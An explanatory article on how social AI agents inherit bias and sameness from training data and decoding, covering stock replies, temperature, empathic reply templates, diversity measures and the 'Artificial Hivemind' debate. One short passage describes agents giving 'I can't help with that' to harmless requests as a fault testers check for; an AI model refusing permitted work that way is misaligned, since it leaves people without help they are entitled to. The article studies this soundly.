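# How social AI agents inherit bias from their training data, and how this limits the variety and independence of their behaviour

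## What data-driven social agents are and how they learn from text

A data-driven social agent is a program that takes part in conversation or other social interaction and learned its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. Chatbots, language-model assistants, simulated survey respondents and programs that post on social networks can all be data-driven social agents. Their replies come from patterns in a training corpus, which is all the text an agent learned from, including the example answers and preference judgements its makers later used to tune it. Inherited bias is a systematic tendency in the agent's behaviour that researchers can trace to that corpus.

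### From written rules to learned replies

Older chatbots followed rules written by hand. The best known is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook on language models, explains that ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in text and substituting words. For example, a rule might look for "I am" followed by some words and return "Why are you" followed by the same words. People still confided in the program, and some asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. If a reply was offensive or dull, Weizenbaum could find the rule responsible and change it.

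In *Data-Driven Dialogue Systems for Social Agents*, Bowden, Oraby and colleagues argued that reply templates suit a fixed task such as booking a flight, but that in social talk either the conversation goes stale or somebody has to write an unmanageable number of exchanges. They proposed a chatbot that would index Twitter conversations, online debates, dialogues between friends and blog posts, then search these for something a person once wrote that fits the current state of the conversation. Further modules would paraphrase the line or change its sentiment and style. Other chatbots of the period trained a neural network on such conversations, and the network then composed new replies word by word. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, an older textbook chapter, lists both designs alongside rule-based chatbots.

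Current assistants also compose their replies, drawing on a far wider corpus. One is Claude Fable 5.2, which the company Anthropic presented in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic described the training material for the earlier Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (program-generated text).

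Social scientists also use language models to simulate people. In older computer simulations of markets or cities, researchers wrote each agent's behaviour as If-Then rules, so an agent could not respond to events outside those rules (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*). A language model needs only a persona, a description of the person it is told to act as, such as their age, gender, race and political orientation. Researchers can ask a thousand such personas a survey question, and this set of simulated respondents is called a "silicon sample".

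Some agents also post on networks of their own. Moltbook, a site modelled on the forum Reddit, opened on January 27, 2026. Many of its members run on OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to a user's own computer and accounts. The Associated Press reported in *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) that users who create OpenClaw agents direct them to join. Plain text files set an agent's character, and *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes principles such as "be genuinely helpful" and "have opinions" from one of these files. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that Moltbook does not restrict human participation, so people may have written some of the posts, which matters to anyone who reads its threads as a record of machine behaviour.

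An assistant, a simulated respondent and a Moltbook agent can all run on the same model. When they do, the difference between them is the text someone has given the model.

### Four stages of training

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learn" and "predict" are shorthand for what happens inside such a system, and Jurafsky and Martin warn against reading more into them.

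Training begins with pretraining. The program runs through an enormous body of text, mostly web pages with books and Wikipedia added, and at each position the model predicts the next word from the words before it. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The size of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next:

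loss = −log p(next word)

If the model had given that word a probability of 0.44, the loss would have been about 0.82; at 0.08, it would have been about 2.53. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. One Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Suppose that "he" follows the words "The professor said that" in 80 of 100 sentences in the corpus, and "she" follows them in the other 20. The model's average loss on those sentences is lowest when it gives "he" a probability of 0.8 and "she" a probability of 0.2. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in its corpus, whether or not they are biased. A real model only approximates them, because the same weights must also fit every other sentence.

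This stage produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. It makes a poor assistant. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model responded with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable guess about what might come next on a web page. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages, together called post-training, that turn a base model into an assistant.

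Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes the model on example answers, comes first. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each paired with a suitable response. Some instructions ask for a sentence to be translated or a review to be labelled as positive or negative, while a request for somebody's social security number is paired with a polite refusal. The model still predicts one token at a time, but now only the response tokens count towards the loss. It learns to answer instructions and picks up the manner of whoever wrote the responses.

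Preference training then uses comparisons between two candidate responses to the same prompt. A person, or another language model, marks which is better, and an algorithm raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The model therefore also learns what to avoid, which example answers alone do not teach. The chosen response need not be good, only better than the alternative. In one published dataset, a prompt asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the preferred answer claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. It was preferred because the other answer was just "Yes". RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that such judgements are useful because people can easily judge many goals that nobody knows how to write as an exact formula, presumably including being good company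 in conversation.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model answers a mathematics problem, for example, and receives a reward if the answer is right. The training program then adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Developers can extend the method to ordinary writing by checking only its form, not its quality. The program might check whether an essay has more than thirty sentences and includes three required words.

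Bias can enter at any of these points, because people produce or select the web pages, example answers and rater preferences. The finished agent has no record of which of these a given habit came from.

### From probabilities to an answer

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a decoding procedure then chooses one. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always adds the most likely word to the text and repeats. It gives the same answer every time for the same model and prompt, and Jurafsky and Martin call the resulting text "generic and often quite repetitive". The alternative is to sample, choosing each word at random according to the probabilities. Each odd word is improbable, but there are so many of them that pure sampling occasionally picks one and spoils the sentence.

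Most systems settle somewhere between the two, and the usual control is a number called the temperature, written τ. Before they become probabilities, the model's outputs are raw scores, one for each word. The program divides every score by τ and only then converts the scores:

p(word) = exp(score/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(score/τ) over all words

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. A lower one widens the gaps between scores and favours the leader, and a higher one flattens the distribution. For a toy vocabulary of four words, Jurafsky and Martin's figures come out like this:

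| Next word | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Temperature can change how strongly a bias shows without any change to the model. In the professor example, where "he" has a probability of 0.8 and "she" 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the proportions in the corpus. At 0.5 the share of "he" rises to about 94 per cent, and with greedy decoding it reaches 100 per cent. Amplification is when an agent shows a pattern more strongly than its training corpus does, and here it arises entirely after training. Raising the temperature would undo it but would also produce more odd words everywhere else.

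The prompt also shapes the answer without changing the model's weights. Developers usually place a standing instruction, the system prompt, before anything the user types, and a persona works in the same way. Both change the text from which the model predicts, and therefore the probabilities of what follows. This effect ends with the conversation. Even a thousand personas on one model all use the same weights.

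### Three things called bias

Bias in an agent can refer to three different faults. The first is prejudice, where the agent treats or describes some groups of people worse than others. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the professor sentence: a model trained on it often enough may come to link professors with men only. The second is a skew in opinions. Authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the available text, and the output leans towards their perspectives and topics. The third is narrowness, where the agent keeps giving the same few answers when many would do. Low variety among outputs, within one agent or across several, is called homogeneity. Mode collapse is the case in which a model's output concentrates on one or a few of many acceptable answers.

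Prejudice, skewed opinions and narrow output can each occur without the other two, as three invented cases show. An agent that writes job references is prejudiced if it gives fainter praise to applicants with foreign-sounding names, even if no two references are alike and its answers to political questions divide as the public's do. If 60 per cent of the public answer no to a question and 40 per cent answer yes, a silicon sample that answers 40 per cent no and 60 per cent yes has skewed opinions, though its answers are just as varied and demean nobody. An agent that proposes the same name for every boat produces narrow output without insulting any group or taking a side.

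The distinction matters in practice because fixing one fault may not fix another. Removing insults from the corpus will not make an agent produce more names for boats, and raising the sampling temperature will vary the wording of a prejudiced reference without making it fair.

Similarity is also not a fault in itself. If two agents both answer "4" to 2 + 2, neither is biased. Judging whether a set of answers is too uniform requires a matched baseline, which is the similarity or spread expected without the suspected bias. People's answers to the same question are one example. For 2 + 2, the expected answers don't vary. But people asked to name a boat would give many different names, so an agent that always gives the same one varies far less than they do.

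### General behaviour and independence

Writers in this field use "generic" in two nearly opposite senses. A generic reply is a stock reply, such as "That sounds interesting, tell me more", which would fit almost any message and says little about the one it answers. Agents trained on conversation are prone to such replies. But a "generic" agent can also mean a general-purpose one, which can handle a wide range of situations. A clearer term for this quality is general behaviour, meaning behaviour that stays suitable for situations and speakers the training corpus covers thinly. For example, if a goat farmer describes a sick animal in a regional dialect, an agent with general behaviour understands the dialect and answers about the goat. A stock reply such as "I'm sorry to hear that" would be safe but useless, and it can hide the agent's lack of general behaviour because it doesn't look wrong.

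Two agents are independent on a question if, after accounting for the facts of the question, one agent's answer or error gives no information about the other's. Suppose two agents each get one question in ten wrong on a set of equally hard questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one question in a hundred. If they share a model and get the same questions wrong, that can rise to one in ten, in which case consulting the second agent adds nothing.

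Agents can make the same mistake without communicating. Two runs of one model sample their answers separately, but from the same probabilities. If those probabilities favour a particular wrong answer, seeing it from one run is good reason to expect it from the other.

Whether two agents agree does not show whether one depends on the other. An agent instructed to contradict another agent's posts will never give the same answer, but anyone who has read the first post can predict the second. Conversely, two calculators designed by separate teams agree on every sum because both do the arithmetic correctly.

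## Why agents trained on conversation give stock replies

Generic replies became a well-known problem around 2015, when researchers began training neural networks to write replies. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network to predict the next sentence of a conversation from the sentences before it. They trained one version on film subtitles and another on IT helpdesk conversations. They reported that the model could hold simple conversations and needed few hand-written rules, "despite optimizing the wrong objective function".

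Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, trained similar networks on film scripts and had them produce the most probable next line. Most of these lines were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". In one scene somebody says "oh", somebody else asks "what's the matter, honey?", and the network's next line is "I don't know". (The line in the script was only "oh".)

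Serban and colleagues suggested several causes of the stock replies. The networks may have seen too little dialogue to learn more than the most frequent lines. Punctuation marks and pronouns made up most of the text, and since every token counts equally in the loss, they dominated training. Two lines of context may also have been too few to show what a scene was about. But networks of the same type translated well, so the cause seemed to be something about conversation itself.

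### Many good replies, each of them rare

A remark in conversation can have many good replies with different meanings. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, give the example of a remark about a film, "I would add Metropolis to the list". One reply praises the film, another praises its background art, a third praises its director, and a fourth asks whether the film is based on a book. Two French translations of the remark, by contrast, differ only in how they render "I would add".

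Wu and colleagues split the training loss for a reply y to a message x into two parts:

−log p(y|x) = −log p(words of y|x) − log p(y|words of y, x)

The first part concerns which words the reply contains, and the second their order. The network does best on the first part by giving each word a probability in proportion to its frequency across all the replies. "Film" appears in several replies to the Metropolis remark, but "director" and "background" appear only once each. The more varied the replies, the less probability any one of them can have. For the second part, Wu and colleagues derive, under simplifying assumptions, that training mainly rewards word sequences that are common in the corpus, whatever the message. Both parts favour a reply made of common words in a common order.

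Suppose a message has 95 good specific replies, each with a probability of 0.01, and "I don't know" has the remaining 0.05. The vague reply is five times as probable as any specific one, even though 95 per cent of people would say something specific. Short replies have a further advantage, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words. If every word has a probability of 0.5, a four-word reply has a probability of about 0.06 and a twelve-word reply about 0.0002.

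Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested this explanation by making translation more like conversation. They took 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences and shuffled some of the German sentences, so that an English sentence no longer corresponded to one particular translation. They trained the same kind of network on each version and measured the length and word entropy of its output. Word entropy falls when a text uses fewer different words.

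| Training data | Output length, % of human text | Entropy of output | Entropy of human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 81.3 | 7.92 | 8.91 |
| Translation, unshuffled | 98.9 | 9.98 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 25% shuffled | 97.9 | 9.81 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 96.6 | 9.66 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 92.6 | 9.39 | 10.2 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 74.0 | 4.46 | 10.2 |

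Shuffling made the translations shorter and their words more common without changing the amount of data, so a shortage of data can't be the only cause of dull output. But the effect is small until the last row, where the English sentence gives no information about the German one. A shuffled translation is also wrong, whereas a second reply about Metropolis is as good as the first. Wei and colleagues claim only that the many plausible replies could be one cause of dull output.

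### How decoding turns an occasional reply into the usual one

Even when an agent learns the proportions in its training data correctly, its decoding method can distort them. In the professor example, sampling at a temperature of 1 produced "he" 80 per cent of the time, as in the corpus, while greedy decoding produced it every time.

The gap is much wider in conversation. In the example with 95 specific replies, sampling produces "I don't know" 5 per cent of the time, as people do, while always choosing the most likely reply produces it every time, 20 times as often as in the corpus.

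Serban and colleagues' networks produced dull replies when they used beam search, a procedure that extends several candidate replies at once to find one with a high overall probability. When they sampled from the networks instead, the problem disappeared, and the replies contained many words specific to the topic.

*A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) mentions stock replies only in passing, but it measures two related faults: output that is too short and output that repeats itself. In its experiments, translation systems received only part of each source sentence, so the source determined less of the output. Both faults appeared in the most likely outputs, but 1,000 random samples for each sentence showed no marked repetition and at most a very slight length bias.

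In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue that a model's likeliest output, which MAP decoding selects, may hold only a tiny share of the probability, so it is little guide to what the model has learned. A test for inherited bias that uses only these outputs therefore measures the effects of the decoding procedure as well as those of training.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choosing the likeliest reply is best under a rule that gives full marks for the exact target and nothing for anything else. This rule makes little sense for conversation. If a person happened to reply to the Metropolis remark by praising the director, a good comment on the artwork would score as low as gibberish.

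Sampling occasionally produces an odd word that spoils a sentence. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) suggests this happens because the model is least reliable about improbable words. Developers can exclude those words, but doing so, like lowering the temperature, shifts some probability back to the most common ones.

The temperature setting still matters for recent models. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 language models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree", first at a temperature of 1 and then at 0. At 0, several models that had given unusual answers gave more common ones. WizardLM-2's answers, for example, became on average about four times as common among the other models' answers. But the setting took effect in only 58 of the 105 services. Answers from the other 47, which included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, varied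 as much as before, so their users can't switch between sampling and taking the top answer. Post-training can also concentrate probability on a few answers, so that even sampling produces little variety.

### Scoring a reply by what the message adds

One remedy from 2015 leaves the trained network alone and changes how the program chooses among candidate replies. Each candidate loses points for being probable whatever the message was. If S is the message and T the reply, the program picks the T with the highest score:

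score = log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

Here p(T|S) is the probability of the reply given the message, p(T) is its probability when the message is unknown, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ = 0, there is no penalty and the program picks the most likely reply to the message. Setting λ to 1 makes the score the logarithm of p(T|S)/p(T), the ratio that measures how many times more likely the reply is when the message is known. Statisticians call this logarithm mutual information, which gives the remedy its name.

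Suppose that "I don't know" has a p(T|S) of 0.05 and a p(T) of 0.02, while a specific reply has 0.01 and 0.0001. A third candidate is a garbled string that happens to repeat a rare word from the message. The scores, with natural logarithms, are:

| Reply | p(T given S) | p(T) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.00 | −1.04 | 0.92 |
| Specific reply | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | 0.00 | 4.61 |
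| Garbled string | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 | −11.51 | −2.30 | 6.91 |

Without the penalty, "I don't know" scores highest. At λ = 0.5, the specific reply scores highest, because the message makes it 100 times more likely than usual and makes "I don't know" only 2.5 times more likely. At λ = 1, the garbled string scores highest, even though it is a terrible reply. Almost nobody would write it without having seen the message, so the penalty barely affects it. With these numbers, the specific reply scores highest only when λ is between about 0.30 and 0.75.

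Bayes' rule turns the score into another form. Apart from a term that is the same for every candidate, it equals

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The new quantity, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. A reply therefore scores well if a reader could guess the message from it, which isn't possible with "I don't know" because it could answer many different messages.

On two collections of conversations, the method produced more diverse and more appropriate replies. It improved both the ratings from human judges and BLEU, a score based on the words and phrases a reply shares with a reference reply. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) lists the method's drawbacks. The second form needs another network, trained to predict messages from replies. The program carried 200 candidates through its search to have enough variety to choose from,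 which made it much slower. Somebody also has to set λ and another setting that adjusts for length, because neither is learned from the training data.

Jiang and de Rijke also suspected that the trained networks were over-confident, putting too much probability on their top word. In their own network, the top word's probability kept growing as a reply went on, so replies that began dull became duller. They proposed adding a term to the training loss that penalises concentrated probabilities. If they are right, some of the amplification happens during training, before any decoding. Their evidence was thin because they plotted replies to only one message, and at the time nobody had published a test of whether the added term makes replies less dull.

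### When a common reply is a good one

Judges can rate a chatbot's replies as sensible even when they say nothing of substance. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, showed this with GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70 per cent of its replies sensible, against 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. The researchers therefore also asked whether each reply was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis" but would suit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer would be specific. GenericBot scored zero for specificity and DialoGPT 39 per cent.

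Their own chatbot, Meena, had 2.6 billion weights and learned from 40 billion words of social-media conversation. It averaged 72 per cent across the two questions, or 79 per cent with a filter and better-tuned decoding, compared with 86 per cent for people. Versions of Meena that predicted human replies better also scored higher with the judges, so earlier chatbots were probably dull partly because they had learned their corpus poorly.

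The human figure is also a useful baseline. People's statements were sensible 97 per cent of the time, so an average of 86 per cent across sensibleness and specificity implies that only about 75 per cent were specific. The other quarter or so would fit other conversations too, so an agent that never gave stock replies would seem stranger than one that gave a few. The measurement is rough, because judges agreed on specificity only 66 per cent of the time.

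Some common replies are easy to mistake for generic ones. A correct consensus answer, such as "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, changes when the question names another country. A polite convention such as "You're welcome" carries little information, but it belongs after thanks and would be odd after most other remarks, so the mutual-information score penalises it only slightly.

A cautious refusal is harder to classify. "I can't help with that" may be the right reply to many different requests for dangerous instructions, and its sameness is then deliberate. It becomes a fault when the agent also gives it to harmless requests, so a tester has to check which messages draw the refusal, not just how often it occurs. A strong penalty on common replies could also do harm, because it would favor a detailed answer to a dangerous request, which is rare, over a refusal.

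### A shared template for sympathy

A reply can be specific in every sentence and still follow a stock pattern. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, studied replies to people who had asked for support on Reddit. They defined ten tactics, including paraphrasing the person's words, validating their feelings, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience. They had human raters mark the tactics in each reply, represented each reply as a string of letters, and looked for a pattern that many strings shared.

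The replies of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to 101 posts often followed a single template. The reply may open with an expression of emotion, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then paraphrases and validates, gives advice and information, and alternates between encouragement and more advice. This template matched 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies and 40 per cent of those by 27 paid writers with a background in psychology. When it matched a model's reply, it covered 85 to 92 per cent of the tactics in that reply.

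Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether the pattern held beyond the replies it was fitted to, using three newer models and 1,000 posts, with a language model marking the tactics. The pattern matched 60 to 83 per cent of the models' replies but only 6.4 per cent of the human replies, which were top-rated Reddit comments. None of the six models is among the leading ones at the end of 2026.

The big difference between the two human figures shows that the result depends heavily on who is writing. The paid writers had instructions to answer as a close friend would and to give their best empathic response, while 68 per cent of the Reddit comments disclosed something personal. None of the first three models ever did. The models had to answer as a peer supporter in 100 to 150 words, and this difference in instructions may explain some of the gap between them and the paid writers. But a few of the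 paid writers may have used AI, which would make the human replies look more uniform than they were.

The models largely favoured the same tactics as the paid writers but used them more uniformly. For example, 91 per cent of the writers' replies contained a paraphrase, compared with 97 to 100 per cent of the models'. This looks like amplification of a pattern in the training data, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the human replies came from 27 writers rather than the training corpus, and nobody has measured how often the template occurs in that corpus.

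Differences in word choice can hide a shared order of tactics. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (2024) found clear differences in vocabulary among earlier models. Llama 2 favoured casual words such as "hey" and "totally", and Mistral apologised more. A test based on words would have told these models apart but could miss a shared order of tactics.

People like replies that follow the template. Raters who did not know who had written each reply gave the first three models between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, and the paid writers 3.71. Preference training rewards what raters like, so it may well reinforce the template, though Gueorguieva and colleagues did not trace where the models learned it. They expect people to miss the pattern at first and to find it obvious after several conversations. But each rater saw only four to eight replies, by a mixture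 of authors, so the ratings don't measure whether someone who confides in the same assistant every week would tire of the template.

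## How sameness in answers is measured, and how much there is

A test of word choice and a test of structure can give opposite results on the same replies, as they would for the sympathy template. Any claim that agents give similar answers therefore depends on the measure of similarity and the baseline.

### Five measures of variety

The simplest measure is the number of different two-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of two-word sequences. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six sequences, four of them different, for a score of 0.67. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" have no sequence in common and score 1, the maximum. The second pair gets the higher score for variety even though both its sentences express the same idea, that time flows like water.

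Researchers usually compare the meaning of answers by measuring embedding similarity. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of hundreds of numbers, and texts on related subjects get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Researchers average this cosine over all pairs of answers.

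Another approach is to sort the answers into kinds and work out the share p of each kind. The effective number of answers is

effective number = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

where the part in brackets is the entropy of the shares. Four equally common answers give an effective number of 4. If eight people out of ten name an oak, one a pine and one a maple, the effective number is only 1.9, because the pine and the maple are rare. Somebody has to decide which answers count as the same, which is easy for trees and harder for essays.

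The Vendi score avoids that decision by using similarities. A program puts the similarity of each pair of answers in a square table, divides the table by the number of answers, and computes its eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the score is 2 when s = 0, 1.4 when s = 0.8, and 1 when s = 1.

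These three measures can disagree, as some invented sets of ten answers show:

| Ten answers | Average similarity | Effective number | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nine identical, one unrelated | 0.80 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Ten different answers, every pair at 0.8 | 0.80 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Five of one answer, five of an unrelated one | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ten unrelated answers | 0.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

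Average similarity alone can't distinguish nine identical answers and one outlier from ten different answers on the same topic, because both sets can average 0.80.

Answer surprisal measures how unusual an answer is among the answers that others give. It is −log₂ p bits, where p is the share of others who give that answer. An answer that half the others give has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that an eighth of them give has 3 bits. Variety within one agent needs a separate measurement, because an agent can name gouda every time somebody asks for a cheese and still score high if the others say cheddar.

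### The same idea in different words

As in the river example, real answers differ more in wording than in meaning. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), pairs of answers to five open-ended requests had an average embedding similarity of 0.946. On average, only about 25 per cent of the three-word sequences found in either answer of a pair appeared in both.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 language models on 279 open-ended requests, with at least 30 answers from each model to each request. They used 25 measures, from embedding similarity to the use of headings, and put them on a common scale:

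N = (D_random − D_between) ÷ (D_random − D_within)

Each D is an average distance between two answers. D_within is for two answers by one model to the same request, D_between is for answers by two models to the same request, and D_random is for answers drawn at random from all the models and requests. N is 1 when two models' answers to the same request differ no more than one model's repeated answers do, and 0 when they are as far apart as randomly drawn answers.

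Embedding distances were 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, so N was about 0.91. N was only 0.34 for BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, and close to 0.1 for the way an answer opens or closes. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words".

To check the measures against human judgement, eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings of meaning at 0.42, but did not correlate significantly with the ratings of form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the annotators gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. High embedding similarity is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain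 the same idea, and the best-known study of sameness relies on it.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, assembled Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,000 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot. They had each model they tested answer 100 of these queries 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. For each model and query, they then averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, answers to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

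"Artificial Hivemind" uses a request for a metaphor about time as its main example. It plots 1,250 answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional map and describes two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It also takes the 50 most similar answers to each query and counts how many models wrote them. The average was about eight. If each model's answers were distinct from the others', all 50 would come from one model. The paper uses its title as the name for this sameness, and warns that repeated exposure to such similar text could narrow human thought.

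Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated queries are far too easy a comparison for answers to the same query. Two answers to the same query share a topic and vocabulary, whoever writes them, while a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen share neither. A fairer comparison would use pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as one that describes time as a river and one that describes it as a thief.

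Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs in the answers of 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. For 15 queries, they used a language model to label the main idea of each answer. For 50 queries, they used a clustering program to group the answers' embeddings, and counted pairs from different groups as different ideas.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
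|---|---|---|---|
| Different queries | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas by label | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same query, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same query, all pairs | not given | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' own test with min-p sampling, a method meant to add variety. Their figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high. A similarity of 0.8 is far above what unrelated answers score, but between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas also exceed it.

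The objection reduces the effect but does not remove it. Pairs overall exceed 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. Even if every pair that shared an idea exceeded 0.8, at least about 43 to 52 per cent of all pairs would have to share an idea for the overall share to reach 61 per cent. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from different selections of queries and models. The lower figures for pairs with different ideas also come from models' answers, so they include any style the models share.

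### One river and many small streams

The evidence for two clusters is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, 50 times each. A two-dimensional map like the one in the original study captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation among the answers. On the full embeddings, three clustering methods found 4 to 52 groups per topic, depending on the method and its settings. On the original models' time metaphors, they found 4 to 44 under the main settings. The methods disagree too much for the exact number to mean much, but none of them supports a division into two.

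A language model also labelled what each of the 750 new answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 132 answers listed several metaphors.

Those lists greatly raise the effective number of metaphors. It is 6.2 when every metaphor is counted, but 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, and the river accounts for 85.1 per cent of those answers. Most of the apparent variety came from five models that answered with lists, and a user who wants one metaphor will usually get the river.

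The river's share was even higher in the 43 original models' answers, at 90.2 per cent, and weaving's was 3.3 per cent. The concentration in the main example is therefore real, although the description of its shape was wrong. But the example is not typical. Measured by how similar each model's answers were to one another, time was the least varied of the 12 topics, all of which Schaeffer and colleagues chose before collecting any answers.

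They also reproduced the finding that a single model repeats itself. Across their 15 models and 12 topics, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same request was 0.805. Their models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the high similarity is not limited to the models in the original study.

The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is harder to interpret. If the models' answers were indistinguishable, the 50 most similar would come from about 22 models, the same as 50 drawn at random. Eight is between one and 22, and nobody has measured the equivalent count for 25 independent writers.

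The study also did not collect answers from people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, so models that favour it might be copying human habits faithfully or exaggerating them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the queries, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

In a revision posted on October 6, 2026, Jiang and colleagues now describe "two visually prominent regions" on the map, with the weaver as the secondary one, and acknowledge that the figure for random pairs is not a matched baseline. The abstract still refers to "strikingly similar outputs" from different models, and the discussion of limitations still mentions a river and weaver dichotomy.

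### People and models on the same task

A few studies do include human answers to the same questions. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. They had to list unusual uses for a common object, such as a fork, name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible, and write a chain of words in which each follows from the last. Because all three tests produce lists, a model's habits of phrasing affect the similarity scores less than they would in a story.

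Wenger and Kenett found that models matched or beat people on the originality of individual answers, but the models' answers were much more alike than people's. To keep closely related models from producing this result, they based their statistical tests on seven models from seven developers. They also removed 12 of the original 114 participants as suspected bots and repeated part of the analysis with answers that other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common. A system prompt asking for more creativity made the models' answers slightly more varied, but people's answers still varied more. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reports the same main finding.

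The study still measures similarity with embeddings, but both groups answered the same questions and were measured the same way. The shared topic makes people's answers more similar too, so it can't by itself explain the difference.

Differences in length and coverage can still complicate such a comparison. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The average embedding similarity was 0.535 among answers written by language models and 0.347 among those written by people. But the models' answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, while people's had a median of 12 words and one theme. Two answers that each list four common concerns will overlap more than two short answers that each make a different demand. The models' answers individually covered more but differed less from one another, as Wenger and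 Kenett also found.

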